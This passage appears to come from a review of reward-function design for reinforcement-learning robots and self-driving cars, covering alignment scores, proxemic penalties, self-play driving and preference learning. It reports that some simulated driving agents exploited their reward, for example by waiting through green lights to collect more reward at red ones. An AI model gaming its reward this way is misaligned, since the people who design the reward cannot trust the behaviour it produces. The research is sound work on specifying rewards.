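The reward function gives the first two options the same value, because its discomfort penalty starts at 20 cm, and it scores the gamble above staying put, the reverse of the person's ranking. The two rankings match on the other eight of the ten pairs, so the score is (8 − 1) / √(10 × 9), or 0.74.

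That score looks fairly good, even though the reward would lead a robot to hit someone on every second trip. The score gives every pair the same weight regardless of the stakes, and adding a few more harmless trips to the set would raise it. A designer should therefore also look at the pairs on which the reward and the person disagree.

The score can be computed without knowing the correct reward or doing a training run. Adding potential-based hints to the reward doesn't change the score if the compared trajectories start the same way. The ranking can also be short. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 varied trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

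Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people choose between two rewards. They showed 11 practitioners a ranking of 12 Hungry Thirsty trajectories and asked them to pick the reward that fitted it better. The rewards came from those that Booth's participants had written, and some were rescaled. When they had only the rewards to compare, the practitioners picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 93% with the score, and to 95% with the score and a plot of the rankings. The practitioners also tended to be faster with these aids, but the difference was not statistically significant and did not include the time spent ranking the trajectories.

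### Eight weights for a lunar lander

Choosing between two reward functions is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 other practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, to set the weights of eight reward terms in Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. The terms covered distance to the pad, speed, tilt, leg contact, use of two kinds of engine, crashing and landing safely.

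Participants watched 15 pairs of video clips, each marked with the preference of somebody who knew the task. All 11 could see each clip's return under their current weights, and six also saw the alignment score. They could not train agents, so they had less information than most designers do. Participants without the score adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and those with it 44 times, but one person made five adjustments and another made 89.

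Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of tests for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. The averages conceal how uneven the results were:

- Without the score: 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% and 99%
- With the score: 0%, 17%, 60%, 99%, 100% and 100%

The difference is just statistically significant, but one more success in the first group would have doubled its average.

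The weights explain some of the failures. Two participants gave the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad. A third rewarded crashing, and none of the three participants' landers reached the pad.

Two participants chose the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and safe landing, but one achieved 100% and the other 0%. The unsuccessful participant's reward also subtracted 0.1 for each step of main-engine use, so 100 such steps would cancel the entire reward of 10 for landing safely. This may be the same error as in Hungry Thirsty, though the two rewards also differed in their weights for tilt, speed and the side engine.

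The participant with 17% rewarded only a safe landing. Such a reward gives the lander little guidance early in training, and it is the same whether or not the lander lands on the pad. Its alignment score was 0.73, well above the 0.62 of one of the rewards that achieved 100%, so a good score does not guarantee that an agent will learn the task. Tuning remained laborious even with the score, so Muslimani and colleagues then trained a reward model to maximise it.

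Designers working on Hungry Thirsty and Lunar Lander did not have to consider anyone's feelings, such as what a person would find frightening. A suitable formula also existed for both tasks. The list [0, 0, 1, 1] defines the first, and the lander's standard hand-written reward, which uses the same eight terms, succeeded in every test. Many participants still failed, which supports the claim that people have trouble writing a formula even where one exists. Kim and colleagues' "psychological factors" cannot be the whole explanation, because part of the difficulty lies in writing any reward.

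The 41 participants, many of them students, spent only a short session on toy problems, so it is hard to tell how large a part this plays. A team of engineers with months to work would probably catch a wrong sign. But they would also have more terms to balance and no one-line task metric to check the result against.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

If written rewards are so often wrong, a robot might do better not to take them literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that it should treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted in the settings the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in those settings:

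probability of writing a reward ∝ e^(βV)

The written reward produces some behaviour in the training setting, and V is the return of that behaviour by the designer's true standards. The constant β measures the designer's competence. With β = 1, a designer is about 7.4 times as likely to write a reward whose behaviour is truly worth 5 as one whose behaviour is worth 3. The robot uses this assumption to infer the possible true rewards from the written one.

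In their example, a designer tests a robot on dirt and grass, and the robot later comes across lava. The reward has no penalty for lava, but the training map had no lava either, so a designer who wanted the robot to avoid lava and one who didn't care would have been equally likely to write that reward. The robot should therefore treat the value of crossing lava as unknown rather than assume lava is harmless. If it then picks the route with the best worst-case outcome, it avoids the lava. A robot tested only among walking adults could treat a missing penalty for crowding a wheelchair user in the same way.

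In simulation, these robots entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector. Both kinds of robot did worse when software first sorted the terrain into known types. The software could mistake lava for the goal, which misled the literal robots. The cautious robots had a harder inference problem, because they had to find rewards on the raw sensor data that matched behaviour based on the sorted terrain, and estimate the uncertainty of those rewards. No people took part, and the researchers supplied the faulty rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that such a cautious robot would avoid unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as a pot of gold.

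Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, since many participants' rewards worked in some layouts but not in others. The support is only partial, because participants knew that food and water could be in any two corners and so should have considered the layouts in which their rewards failed. The method also assumes that designers' errors are random, whereas scoring individual moments instead of sums is a systematic error.

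### One reward for each place

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, proposed a way to make rewards easier to write. The designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and software looks for a common reward under which all the resulting behaviours are good.

Suppose a robot needs one weight for comfort relative to delay. In a wide hall, any weight above 2 makes the robot give people enough room, and the designer chooses 50. In a narrow corridor, any weight below 10 lets the robot get past people, and the designer chooses 1. Neither choice works in both places, but together they show that the true weight probably lies between 2 and 10.

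Ratner and colleagues asked online workers to set reward weights with sliders, either for one environment at a time or for all of them at once. Thirty workers did this for grid maps and 60 for a simulated robot arm. Writing separate rewards took 51% less time on average. In new environments, the reward combined from them lost 70% less of the achievable true reward than a single reward written for all environments. Separate rewards still produced better results when the software also treated the single reward as evidence, so the inference alone did not explain the benefit.

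The arm's four weights included weights on its distance from a person's head and torso, and no other experiment here came closer to addressing human comfort. But the workers saw the path the arm was supposed to take and only had to reproduce it, so they did not need to know how near a person's head the arm could pass before the person minded.

In follow-up experiments on grid maps, the method's advantage largely disappeared when each map contained only two of the five kinds of terrain, or all five. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Ratner and colleagues conclude that the method works best when each environment is simple but a single reward that works in all of them is hard to find.

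It also assumes that one reward suits every environment, but the collision limit discussed earlier needed a weight five times as large in a narrow corridor as in a wide hall.

Researchers are still looking for better procedures. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a description of the task, derives the outcomes that matter and selects a small set of terms to cover them. It then narrows down the weights by asking people which of two options they prefer. The procedure is meant to prevent redundant terms, loopholes and weights that contradict people's preferences. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) still describes trial and error as laborious and error-prone even for experts, and adds that rewards written by AI models typically far surpass those written by people.

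## Simulation experiments that compare reward formulas

A reward formula can describe a task well and still be hard to learn from. Researchers test for this by training the same kind of agent several times in one simulator, changing only the reward between runs, and comparing the resulting policies. Most of these experiments involve robots in simulated crowds or cars in simulated traffic.

### A bell curve around each person

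Kim and colleagues wanted a formula that designers could adjust with only a few numbers. They chose a bell curve:

reward = w × e^(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here x is the quantity the reward depends on, such as the distance to the nearest person. The weight w sets the height of the curve and is negative for a penalty, μ sets the position of the peak, and σ sets its width. A small σ produces a spike and a very large σ makes the reward almost constant, so a designer can change the shape without writing a new formula.

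The discomfort penalty peaks at 0.25 at a distance of zero, has a σ of 0.2 m and is cut off at 0.5 m. The robot loses 0.15 per step at 20 cm from a person and 0.01 at 50 cm. It gains 10 for arriving and 1.5 for each metre of progress, and loses 10 for a collision. The progress reward stops while the robot is within 0.5 m of a person, and this may matter more than the penalty curve. A robot that moves 25 cm towards its goal while 20 cm from a person forgoes 0.375 in progress reward and loses 0.15 for discomfort.

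Kim and colleagues tested the formula in a simulated 12 m square with 20 people. They compared it with the earlier reward they had criticised for its ninefold imbalance between penalties. The robot forecast where people would walk. The simulated people followed one of two models. In ORCA, each person picks a velocity that avoids collisions as long as the others do their share of the avoiding. In the social force model, people move as if their goals attracted them and their neighbours pushed them away.

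| Pedestrian model | Reward | Mean success rate | Travel time | Time spent intruding on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | Earlier | 77.1% | 14.2 s | 7.4% |
| ORCA | Bell curve | 94.1% | 17.6 s | 3.9% |
| Social force | Earlier | 91.6% | 13.7 s | 5.4% |
| Social force | Bell curve | 92.9% | 15.4 s | 5.8% |

With ORCA, the success rate rose by 17 percentage points and trips took 24% longer. With the social force model, the success rate rose by 1.3 points, less than the typical variation between training runs, while intrusion increased slightly and trips took 12% longer. A team that tested only with the social force model would have had little reason to prefer the new reward.

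The benefit also depended on the robot's forecasts. Two robots without forecasts gained nothing in the ORCA crowd. With the new reward, the success rate rose from 65.0% to 87.9% for a robot that assumed everyone would keep their current velocity, and from 5.5% to 84.9% for one that knew people's true future paths. Better forecasts should help a robot, so the 5.5% probably reflects a fault in the reward or the training. The reward also used the forecasts to penalize the robot for being where somebody was about to walk, and this penalty may have outweighed the others.

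These experiments changed both the size and the shape of the penalties. To tell whether the bell curve itself helped, one would also need to test a straight-line penalty with the same reach and a similar size. The results do show that a short formula with better-chosen numbers can make a large difference, which counts against the strongest reading of Kim and colleagues' own claim about mathematical formulations.

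### A reward built from Hall's zones

*Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) uses four bell curves per person, one for each of Edward Hall's zones of personal space. The curves peak at 0, 0.45, 1 and 2.6 m from the person, with heights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Together they form a circular field with a strength of about 0.62 at the person's position, 0.41 at half a metre, 0.22 at 1 m and 0.06 at 2 m.

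The simulator adds up the fields of everyone the robot can detect and compresses the sum so that it stays below 1. It then averages the result over a disc around the robot with a radius of 5 m, giving nearby points more weight. This average is the social cost, C. At each step the robot receives

−15 × (C now − C one step earlier)

so it loses reward as it moves into people's space and regains it on the way out.

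This is almost the potential-based form, which cannot change the best policy, but Soualhi and colleagues leave out the discount factor of 0.99. Their term therefore equals the exact form minus 0.15C (15 × 0.01 × C) at every step. If C stays at 0.2 for 50 steps, this remainder adds up to a penalty of 1.5 before discounting, as much as the robot earns for 1.5 m of progress. The lasting incentive to keep away from people is thus much weaker than the weight of 15 suggests. The rest of the term cannot change the best policy, but it can change the policy that a robot reaches in limited training.

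The researchers trained two existing navigation networks, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, among 15 simulated people. In one scene people crossed a circle, and in the other they walked along a corridor. The table compares results without any social reward to results with the new one, and each figure is an average of three training runs.

| Network and scene | Success rate | Time within 25 cm of a person | Smallest distance | Travel time |
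|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph, circle | 83% → 87% | 3.8% → 1.4% | 0.48 → 0.65 m | 11.5 → 12.0 s |
| AttnGraph, corridor | 72% → 74% | 6.4% → 2.4% | 0.16 → 0.67 m | 13.4 → 14.4 s |
| MultiSoc, circle | 88% → 89% | 3.5% → 2.3% | 0.48 → 0.58 m | 10.7 → 11.7 s |
| MultiSoc, corridor | 60% → 80% | 5.1% → 4.2% | 0.19 → 0.71 m | 12.4 → 14.5 s |

The robots kept further from people in every case, but their trips were slightly longer. The gains of 4 and 20 percentage points in success are large compared with the variation between training runs, but the other two are not. A comfort term that helps one network can harm another. An alternative reward, which penalised moving quickly towards people, lowered AttnGraph's success rate in the corridor from 72% to 59% but raised MultiSoc's from 60% to 77%.

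Soualhi and colleagues also varied the weight of 15. Larger weights kept increasing the distance to people, but very large ones lowered the success rate because the robot avoided narrow gaps it could have used. This resembles the freezing robot problem, but the cause here is the reward rather than an overcautious forecast.

Soualhi and colleagues measure comfort largely by distance, and the reward is also based largely on distance. A robot that has learned to keep its distance will therefore score well whether or not anyone feels more at ease. The robots also moved more smoothly, which the formula did not directly reward. However, no people rated the trips, and they leave a study of human preferences to future work. The social measures also cover only successful trips, so they leave out encounters that ended in a collision.

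In the corridor experiment by Jafari and colleagues, comfort rose steeply at around half a metre. An increase from 0.48 to 0.65 m could therefore make people noticeably more comfortable if the two teams measured distance in the same way, but it is hard to guess by how much.

### When a better description teaches worse

Neggers's experiments showed that the uncomfortable region around a person is not a circle. Soualhi and colleagues tried a second field, aligned with each pedestrian's direction of motion. Many planners that do not learn already use this kind of field.

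Robots trained with the aligned field spent more time close to people than those trained with the circular field. AttnGraph spent 4.1% of its time within 25 cm of somebody with the aligned field and 1.4% with the circular one, while MultiSoc spent 5.1% and 2.3%. By this measure, the aligned field was no better than having no social reward. Success rates were mixed. AttnGraph succeeded 85% of the time with the aligned field and 87% with the circular one, and MultiSoc succeeded 90% and 89% of the time. With either field, the robots intruded about equally often in front of people and behind them, so they did not learn to prefer one side from the extra information about direction.

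Soualhi and colleagues attribute this to how agents learn. People in a dense crowd keep turning, and an aligned field turns with them, so the penalty can jump even if the robot hasn't changed what it is doing. A circular field changes more smoothly and gives the learning algorithm a steadier signal.

Two other explanations are possible. The penalty depended on people's directions, but the robot observed only their positions and had to infer the directions from earlier positions. The aligned field may also have acted as a weaker penalty, because the exact shape of the field close to a person hardly affects the reward. The averaging around the robot is so broad that a point 3.3 m away still has 61% of the weight of a point at the robot's centre. With the published constants, moving from 3 m to 2 m from a lone pedestrian raises the penalty several times as much as moving from 1 m to contact.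 The robots trained with the aligned field also took shorter routes, as one would expect with a weaker penalty.

Whatever the cause, a designer who encoded the research on personal space more faithfully would have got a robot that behaved less considerately. This is the clearest case so far of agents learning badly from a formula that people can write.

### Waiting or crashing

Progress terms can also encourage crashes. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that finds an obstacle blocking its road. A human driver would wait, but an agent that loses reward whenever it makes no progress may drive into the obstacle, because the crash ends the run and stops the losses.

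Suppose the car loses 0.1 for each step of waiting and 20 for a crash. If γ is 0.99, waiting for ever costs

0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10

and waiting is the better choice. If γ is 0.999, waiting for ever costs 100 and crashing is better. The car should then crash at once, since every step it waits first only adds to the cost. The decision depends entirely on the discount factor, which a designer may have chosen for quite different reasons.

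A crash penalty above 100 would solve the problem in this example. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that adjusting the weights doesn't fix the underlying fault, which is that the penalty applies only at impact and provides no signal about the actions that lead to it. They added a risk penalty that starts before impact. For a stationary obstacle, it extends over roughly the stopping distance given by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which with their constants is 9.7 m at 6 m/s and 4.1 m at 3 m/s. For cars on crossing paths, they use the time to collision under worst-case acceleration. This part of the penalty is 0 at seven seconds or more, 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less.

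They ranked the goals much as a rulebook does and derived the weights from the ranks. Progress and risk have a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. There is no separate penalty for running out of time, but some trade-off between waiting and crashing remains. A stationary car loses 0.125 per step because it is below its desired speed. Creeping into an obstacle incurs a penalty of about 25, as much as 200 steps of waiting, ignoring discounting and the risk penalties on the way.

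To test the risk term, researchers trained cars to cross intersections without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. The table compares the complete reward with the same reward minus the risk term.

| Traffic density | Collisions | Left the road | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 64.0% → 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 45.5% → 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 36.3% → 48.4% |

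Abouelazm and colleagues report that collisions fell by 21% on average. This matches the drop in percentage points, from 50.7% to 29.6%, which is a relative drop of about 42%. But the cars also left the road far more often, perhaps because the risk term pushed them away from other vehicles. If both kinds of accident count as failures, the improvement shrinks to 11.5 points.

The risk term clearly helped, since more cars reached their destination at every density. But the experiment compared only parts of one reward, so it gives no evidence that the formula works better than other teams' rewards. A car that still collides on three trips out of ten is far from safe. The remaining collisions could come from the formula, the learning algorithm or the difficulty of driving from camera and laser data, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

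### Rewarding only the route

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, took the opposite approach and removed most of the terms. Their reward for each step is

r = route × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

"Route" is the percentage of the route that the car completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 if the car follows a rule, such as the speed limit, and less than 1 if it does not. A collision or another serious offence ends the run, and T is a final penalty of 1 for collisions and red-light violations and 0 otherwise. The car's total reward can never exceed 100, so it cannot earn reward indefinitely in any state.

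This formula fails the simplest check by Knox and colleagues, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 and a parked car earns 0. It still gives the right result on the blocked road, where waiting has no penalty and crashing subtracts 1. When the road is clear, a car that crashes loses the reward for the rest of the route, so the best policy is to arrive without breaking any rules. The formula can therefore rank two bad trips in the wrong order and still give the best trip the highest reward.

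Jaeger and colleagues compared it with the reward of Roach, an earlier driving agent. Hand-written rules calculate a desired speed, position and direction at every moment, and Roach's reward adds up terms for matching them. This gives the agent far more guidance, but some agents learned to exploit it. A car earns reward for standing still at a red light, and lights in the simulator are red for a long time and green only briefly, so these agents waited through the green light to collect more reward when it turned red again.

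The comparison depended on the mini-batch size, which is the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over before it adjusts the network. The scores in the table combine route completion with penalties for offences, and a perfect score is 100. Each score is an average over five training runs.

| Reward | Mini-batches of 256 steps | Mini-batches of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
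| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With small batches, the elaborate reward performed best, as earlier research would suggest, but with large batches it failed almost completely. On many routes the car learned to stay still, because a stationary car in its lane already earns the rewards for position and direction. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that averaging over more steps removes the random variation that would otherwise lead an agent to abandon this behavior, but they did not test this explanation separately.

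Large batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. With a batch size of 16,384 and training extended from 10 million to 300 million steps, the policy trained with the simple reward scored 64. A planner using hand-written rules scored 73, but it had advance information about which dangerous situation was coming.

The test favours the simple reward because the test score is route completion reduced by penalties, which is nearly the same quantity that the simple reward trained the agent to maximise. The experiment included only one elaborate reward, and a better-balanced one might not have failed with large batches. Still, the results show that a ranking of reward formulas can reverse when a team trains with more computing power, which adds to the evidence from Booth and colleagues that a reward can suit one training set-up and not another.

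The formula is weak on comfort. Jaeger and colleagues call comfort a subjective human feeling, not a physical quantity, and say that its limits should come from human data. They had no such data for the simulated car, so they set wide limits and warn that the driving might be uncomfortable in a real car. The formula is simple partly because it doesn't settle what those limits should be.

### Training with many weights at once

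If nobody knows the right weights, an agent can learn to drive under all of them. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) did this with self-play, which means training an agent among copies of itself. In its simulator, GigaFlow, one network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian.

The reward has terms for reaching a goal, avoiding collisions, staying centred and aligned in the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and limiting sharp changes of speed. Each agent receives random weights for these terms and can observe only its own. The network learns a different driving style for each set of weights. Some agents drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. After training, a designer can choose a style by setting the weights, without retraining the network.

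The agents drove 1.6 billion km, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The resulting policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, although it was trained without human driving data. On one benchmark it was involved in 187 collisions in 44,097 runs, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

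The agents also drove among copies of themselves, with reward weights that favoured safety. On average, an agent travelled more than 3 million km between incidents, compared with about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because all the drivers around them were cautious and followed the same policy.

GigaFlow's designers call their reward minimalistic, and it contains no scripted manoeuvres, but it has more terms than the reward in *CaRL*. Both projects avoid specifying how the car should drive at each moment and rely on a great deal of practice instead.

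In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a system similar to GigaFlow, training cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Their policy scored about 30 on a CARLA test where GigaFlow's scored 93. Their networks were a tenth of the size and had much less training, so this is not a fair test of GigaFlow's reward, but the individual failures are still informative.

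The cars lost reward for crossing a stop line at a red light. The line covered only their own lane, so some cars drove around it through the oncoming lane. These detours accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the rest arose because CARLA defines a violation differently.

The reward also had no term for yielding, and the policy learned to avoid crashes without learning the human convention about who goes first. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, the cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome only once.

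Sisask and colleagues want to reward yielding, but they have not found a general way to calculate whether a car has yielded. A driver who slows down slightly and lets another car pass may have yielded or may have been slowing down anyway. Most drivers know what yielding is, but engineers struggle to write it down, even though it is an ordinary traffic rule that doesn't depend on anyone's hidden feelings.

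Human examples may help with such conventions by supplying local detail that, in *CaRL*'s terms, a short reward lacks. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports one test in which agents trained by self-play on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of runs among rule-based traffic. Agents also guided by 30 minutes of human driving caused collisions in 16.8% of runs.

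### Simple and complex rewards in unfamiliar traffic

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) compared a simple and a complex version of a GigaFlow-style reward, both with fixed weights. The simple version has terms only for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. The complex version adds terms for comfort, lane keeping, speed and reversing, among others. The team trained the same network with each version for 100 billion steps and tested it on 1,000 difficult traffic scenes.

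The policy trained with the simple reward caused almost no collisions when it drove among copies of itself. Its collision rate was about ten times as high among cars that followed a standard rule-based model, and further training did not steadily reduce it. The policy trained with the complex reward showed the same pattern with an even larger gap, so the extra terms did not prepare it for drivers who behaved differently from itself.

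A drawback of the simple reward was poor comfort. On another benchmark, nuPlan, the policy trained with this reward scored 39 out of 100 for comfort, while a rule-based planner scored 95. The low score is unsurprising because the reward included no incentive for smooth driving.

Distelzweig and colleagues got their best results by combining the two kinds of planner. The rule-based planner drives whenever it can find an acceptable path, and the trained policy drives otherwise. On the difficult scenes with rule-based traffic, this hybrid scored 57, the trained policy alone scored 45, and the rule-based planner alone scored 24.

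They also trained a network with varied weights, as GigaFlow does, and then changed one weight at a time:

- Cutting the collision penalty to a tenth raised collisions that were the car's fault from 3.7% to 4.9%.
- Removing the comfort penalty raised comfort violations from 0.62 to 5.12 per run.
- Cutting one weight for lane alignment to about a fiftieth had no clear effect.
- Halving the speed limit added 4.21 comfort violations per run, probably because the car braked more often.

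Some weights therefore need much less precision than designers might expect, though leaving a term out can matter a great deal. Sisask and colleagues found a similar pattern with the penalty for leaving the road. Cars with very low weights on this penalty left the road more often, but raising the weight beyond a quarter of its maximum made no further difference. Both results come from networks trained with a range of weights, and may not hold for an agent trained with only one.

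The last item in the list also shows that the terms interact. Lowering the speed limit to make people feel safer may make the ride rougher, and a designer would have to measure both effects to notice.

### Simulated people

All these experiments depend on how the simulated people behave. In the crowds simulated by Kim and colleagues, pedestrians avoid one another but ignore the robot. They argue that people in a dense crowd have little room to react anyway, and that human reactions are too varied to model and would interfere with training. Because the pedestrians ignore the robot, it has to do all the avoiding, which makes its task harder in one way. But the robot also can't learn that people will often make room, which helps real robots get through crowds.

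Other simulators simplify pedestrians in different ways. According to *SHRED* (2026), GigaFlow's pedestrians use the same steering model as its vehicles, so they cannot step sideways. Distelzweig and colleagues replay the recorded paths of real pedestrians, so the simulated pedestrians do not react to the car. Sisask and colleagues also use fixed paths. In 64 scenes where a pedestrian walked over a crossing, their car stopped in front of the crossing only 14% of the time and usually drove past behind the pedestrian. A real person might have stopped in alarm or jumped forward, which a fixed path does not allow.

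The choice of pedestrian model can affect results as much as the reward does. When Kim and colleagues tested the earlier reward, switching from ORCA to the social force model raised the success rate from 77.1% to 91.6%. That gain was nearly as large as the one the new formula achieved in the ORCA crowd. A comparison of formulas is therefore more convincing if the same formula performs best with several pedestrian models.

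Within these limits, simulation is a good way to test whether an agent can learn from a reward formula. Researchers can also use it to find loopholes, compare travel times and measure collisions in situations too dangerous to stage with people. It cannot show whether anyone feels safe, because simulated pedestrians have no feelings. If a robot makes a simulated pedestrian swerve but avoids a collision, the run counts as a success, even though a real person might have been badly frightened.

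Researchers could test comfort independently by using a model that other scientists had fitted to people's ratings and keeping it out of the reward. The result would be only as reliable as that model, and existing comfort formulas predict individual ratings poorly.

Moving from a simulator to real sensors is a separate step. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that driving skills learned by self-play from simulated camera images carried over to real-world observations after a light adaptation of the car's perception. This adaptation does not address how people respond to the car.

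Kim and colleagues also tried their trained policy on a small real robot. It moved at up to about 0.6 m/s through a space of roughly 3 by 5 m, where it met one to four walkers. It took about 0.22 seconds to choose each action, which made its movements irregular. The researchers describe how the robot turned or paused to let people pass, but report no ratings from the walkers.

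## Rewards learned from people or written by AI models

Simulations compare reward formulas that somebody has already written, but researchers can also have a computer learn the reward from people's behaviour or judgements, or have an AI model write it. If a learned reward captures something that designers keep failing to express, then a suitable function exists and the difficulty was in writing it by hand. Failing to learn one would be much weaker evidence that none exists, because the computer may have had too few examples or no sensor for what matters.

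### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain examples of good behaviour. Suppose a hospital records its porters walking down a corridor, and a designer lists features of each walk, such as its duration and the smallest distance to another person. As Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, early methods looked for a policy whose features had the same averages as the demonstrations. Many policies can match those averages, so the maximum-entropy method picks the most random distribution of trajectories that matches them.

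Demonstrations suit the kind of knowledge Polanyi described, since a porter can show how to pass a patient without explaining it. But *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Wang, Wang and Min, 2022) points out that good demonstrations are expensive and that designers still have to choose the features carefully. Experts also rarely collide with anyone, so a robot that learns only from them may learn to keep people comfortable without learning how bad a collision is.

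### Learning from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two clips they prefer than to give either one a score. Preference learning trains a reward model on such choices. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the total rewards of two clips, R_A and R_B, into the probability that a person prefers clip B:

P(B) = e^(R_B) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Equal totals give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

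Suppose a robot earns 1 for each metre of progress and loses w for each second it spends within half a metre of a person, where w is unknown. In clip A it covers 5 m and spends two seconds within that distance, for a total of 5 − 2w. In clip B it covers 4 m and never comes that close, for a total of 4. If the computer starts with w = 0, it calculates only a 27% probability that a rater will choose clip B. The rater chooses clip B, so the computer raises w, which lowers clip A's total and makes that choice more likely. At w = 0.73, the probability is 61%.

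With many raters, the split also shows how strong the preference is. If 80% choose clip B, fitting the formula gives a w of about 1.2, without anyone having to specify that number. One second of closeness then cancels 1.2 m of progress.

A neural network can replace the single weight and learn from the same kind of choices, without a list of features. Either way, the usual method assumes that people add up what they see. If they instead judge an encounter by its worst moment, a model that scores each step separately will misinterpret their choices. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) examines a related assumption, about how people weigh uncertain outcomes, using artificial raters in a simulated crowd. Some raters weighed each outcome by its true probability, while others distorted the probabilities, as people often do. The learning method recovered the reward better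 when it assumed the right kind of rater. Learning how people feel about collision risk therefore still requires someone to specify a theory of how they judge risk.

### Robots rated by the people who met them

Wang and colleagues wanted to replace the hand-written formula used in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*. Ten raters, all robotics students or professionals, made 1,500 choices between clips of about 15 seconds. The researchers also steered the simulated robot through 500 runs with a keyboard so the raters would see some good behaviour early.

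In simulated tests with ten pedestrians, the robot trained with the learned reward spent 2.5% of its time within 0.3 m of a person. The best robot trained with the hand-crafted formula spent 17.2% and took slightly longer to arrive. Ten volunteers also walked around a real robot without knowing which policy controlled it. Those who had come close to it rated the learned reward's policy as more comfortable and more natural. They said the robot turned away early and rarely stopped suddenly under that policy.

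But the sudden stops had a second cause. To protect the hardware, the researchers had programmed the robot to stop whenever its policy commanded a turn of more than 90°. The formula had no term for turning, so training with it did not discourage such turns. A turning penalty is easy to write, and Van Der Meer and colleagues include one in their reward.

In *NaviSTAR*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner comparison. They trained two different networks, each once with a hand-written reward and once with a reward learned from 5,000 choices. Eight people then met the real robot and rated comfort and naturalness from 1 to 5. The researchers added the two ratings and multiplied the sum by ten, so scores could range from 20 to 100.

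| Network | Hand-written reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier network | 80 | 89 |
| NaviSTAR | 86 | 93 |

The learned reward added 7 to 9 points, or about 0.4 points on each five-point question. The better network added 4 to 6. This is the most direct evidence that people notice the difference, but eight people is a small sample, and the training algorithm changed along with the reward.

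The hand-written rewards were also weak baselines. NaviSTAR used the 2016 formula, whose 0.2 m margin is narrower than the comfort experiments suggest it should be. The comparison did not include a hand-written penalty that applied at greater distances, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain required learning.

### When a rule labels the clips

In more recent work, rewards based on human judgement do not always perform best. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards for a robot moving among six simulated pedestrians. The robot learned only from a fixed set of half a million recorded steps. One reward was hand-written, one was learned from human choices between clips, and one was learned from choices that a written rule made automatically. For each of three training algorithms, the table gives the share of 500 test runs in which the robot reached its goal.

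| Algorithm | Hand-written | Learned from human choices | Learned from the rule's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 93.4% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
| CQL | 36.4% | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| TD3BC | 82.4% | 62.2% | 90.6% |

With one algorithm, the reward from human choices did far better than the formula. It did far worse with another and no differently with the third. The reward from the rule did best with all three. Chen and colleagues say this is because their rule captures social norms, while human raters are subjective.

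The rule contains little about social norms. It first ranks a clip without a collision above one with a collision. If the clips are equal on collisions, it gives the one with more progress a 0.7 probability of being better, and time spent too close to people can change this by at most 0.1. A clip in which the robot gains a centimetre by staying in somebody's personal space throughout is therefore still rated as more likely to be the better one. The tests measured arrivals, collisions and travel time, which is what the rule mostly rewards, and nobody rated the robot's behaviour.

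The experiment does show that a short written ranking can become a much better reward once a network has converted it into numbers for each step. The designers knew how to rank two clips, but writing a sum of terms that produced the same ranking was harder, much as it was for the participants in Booth and colleagues' study.

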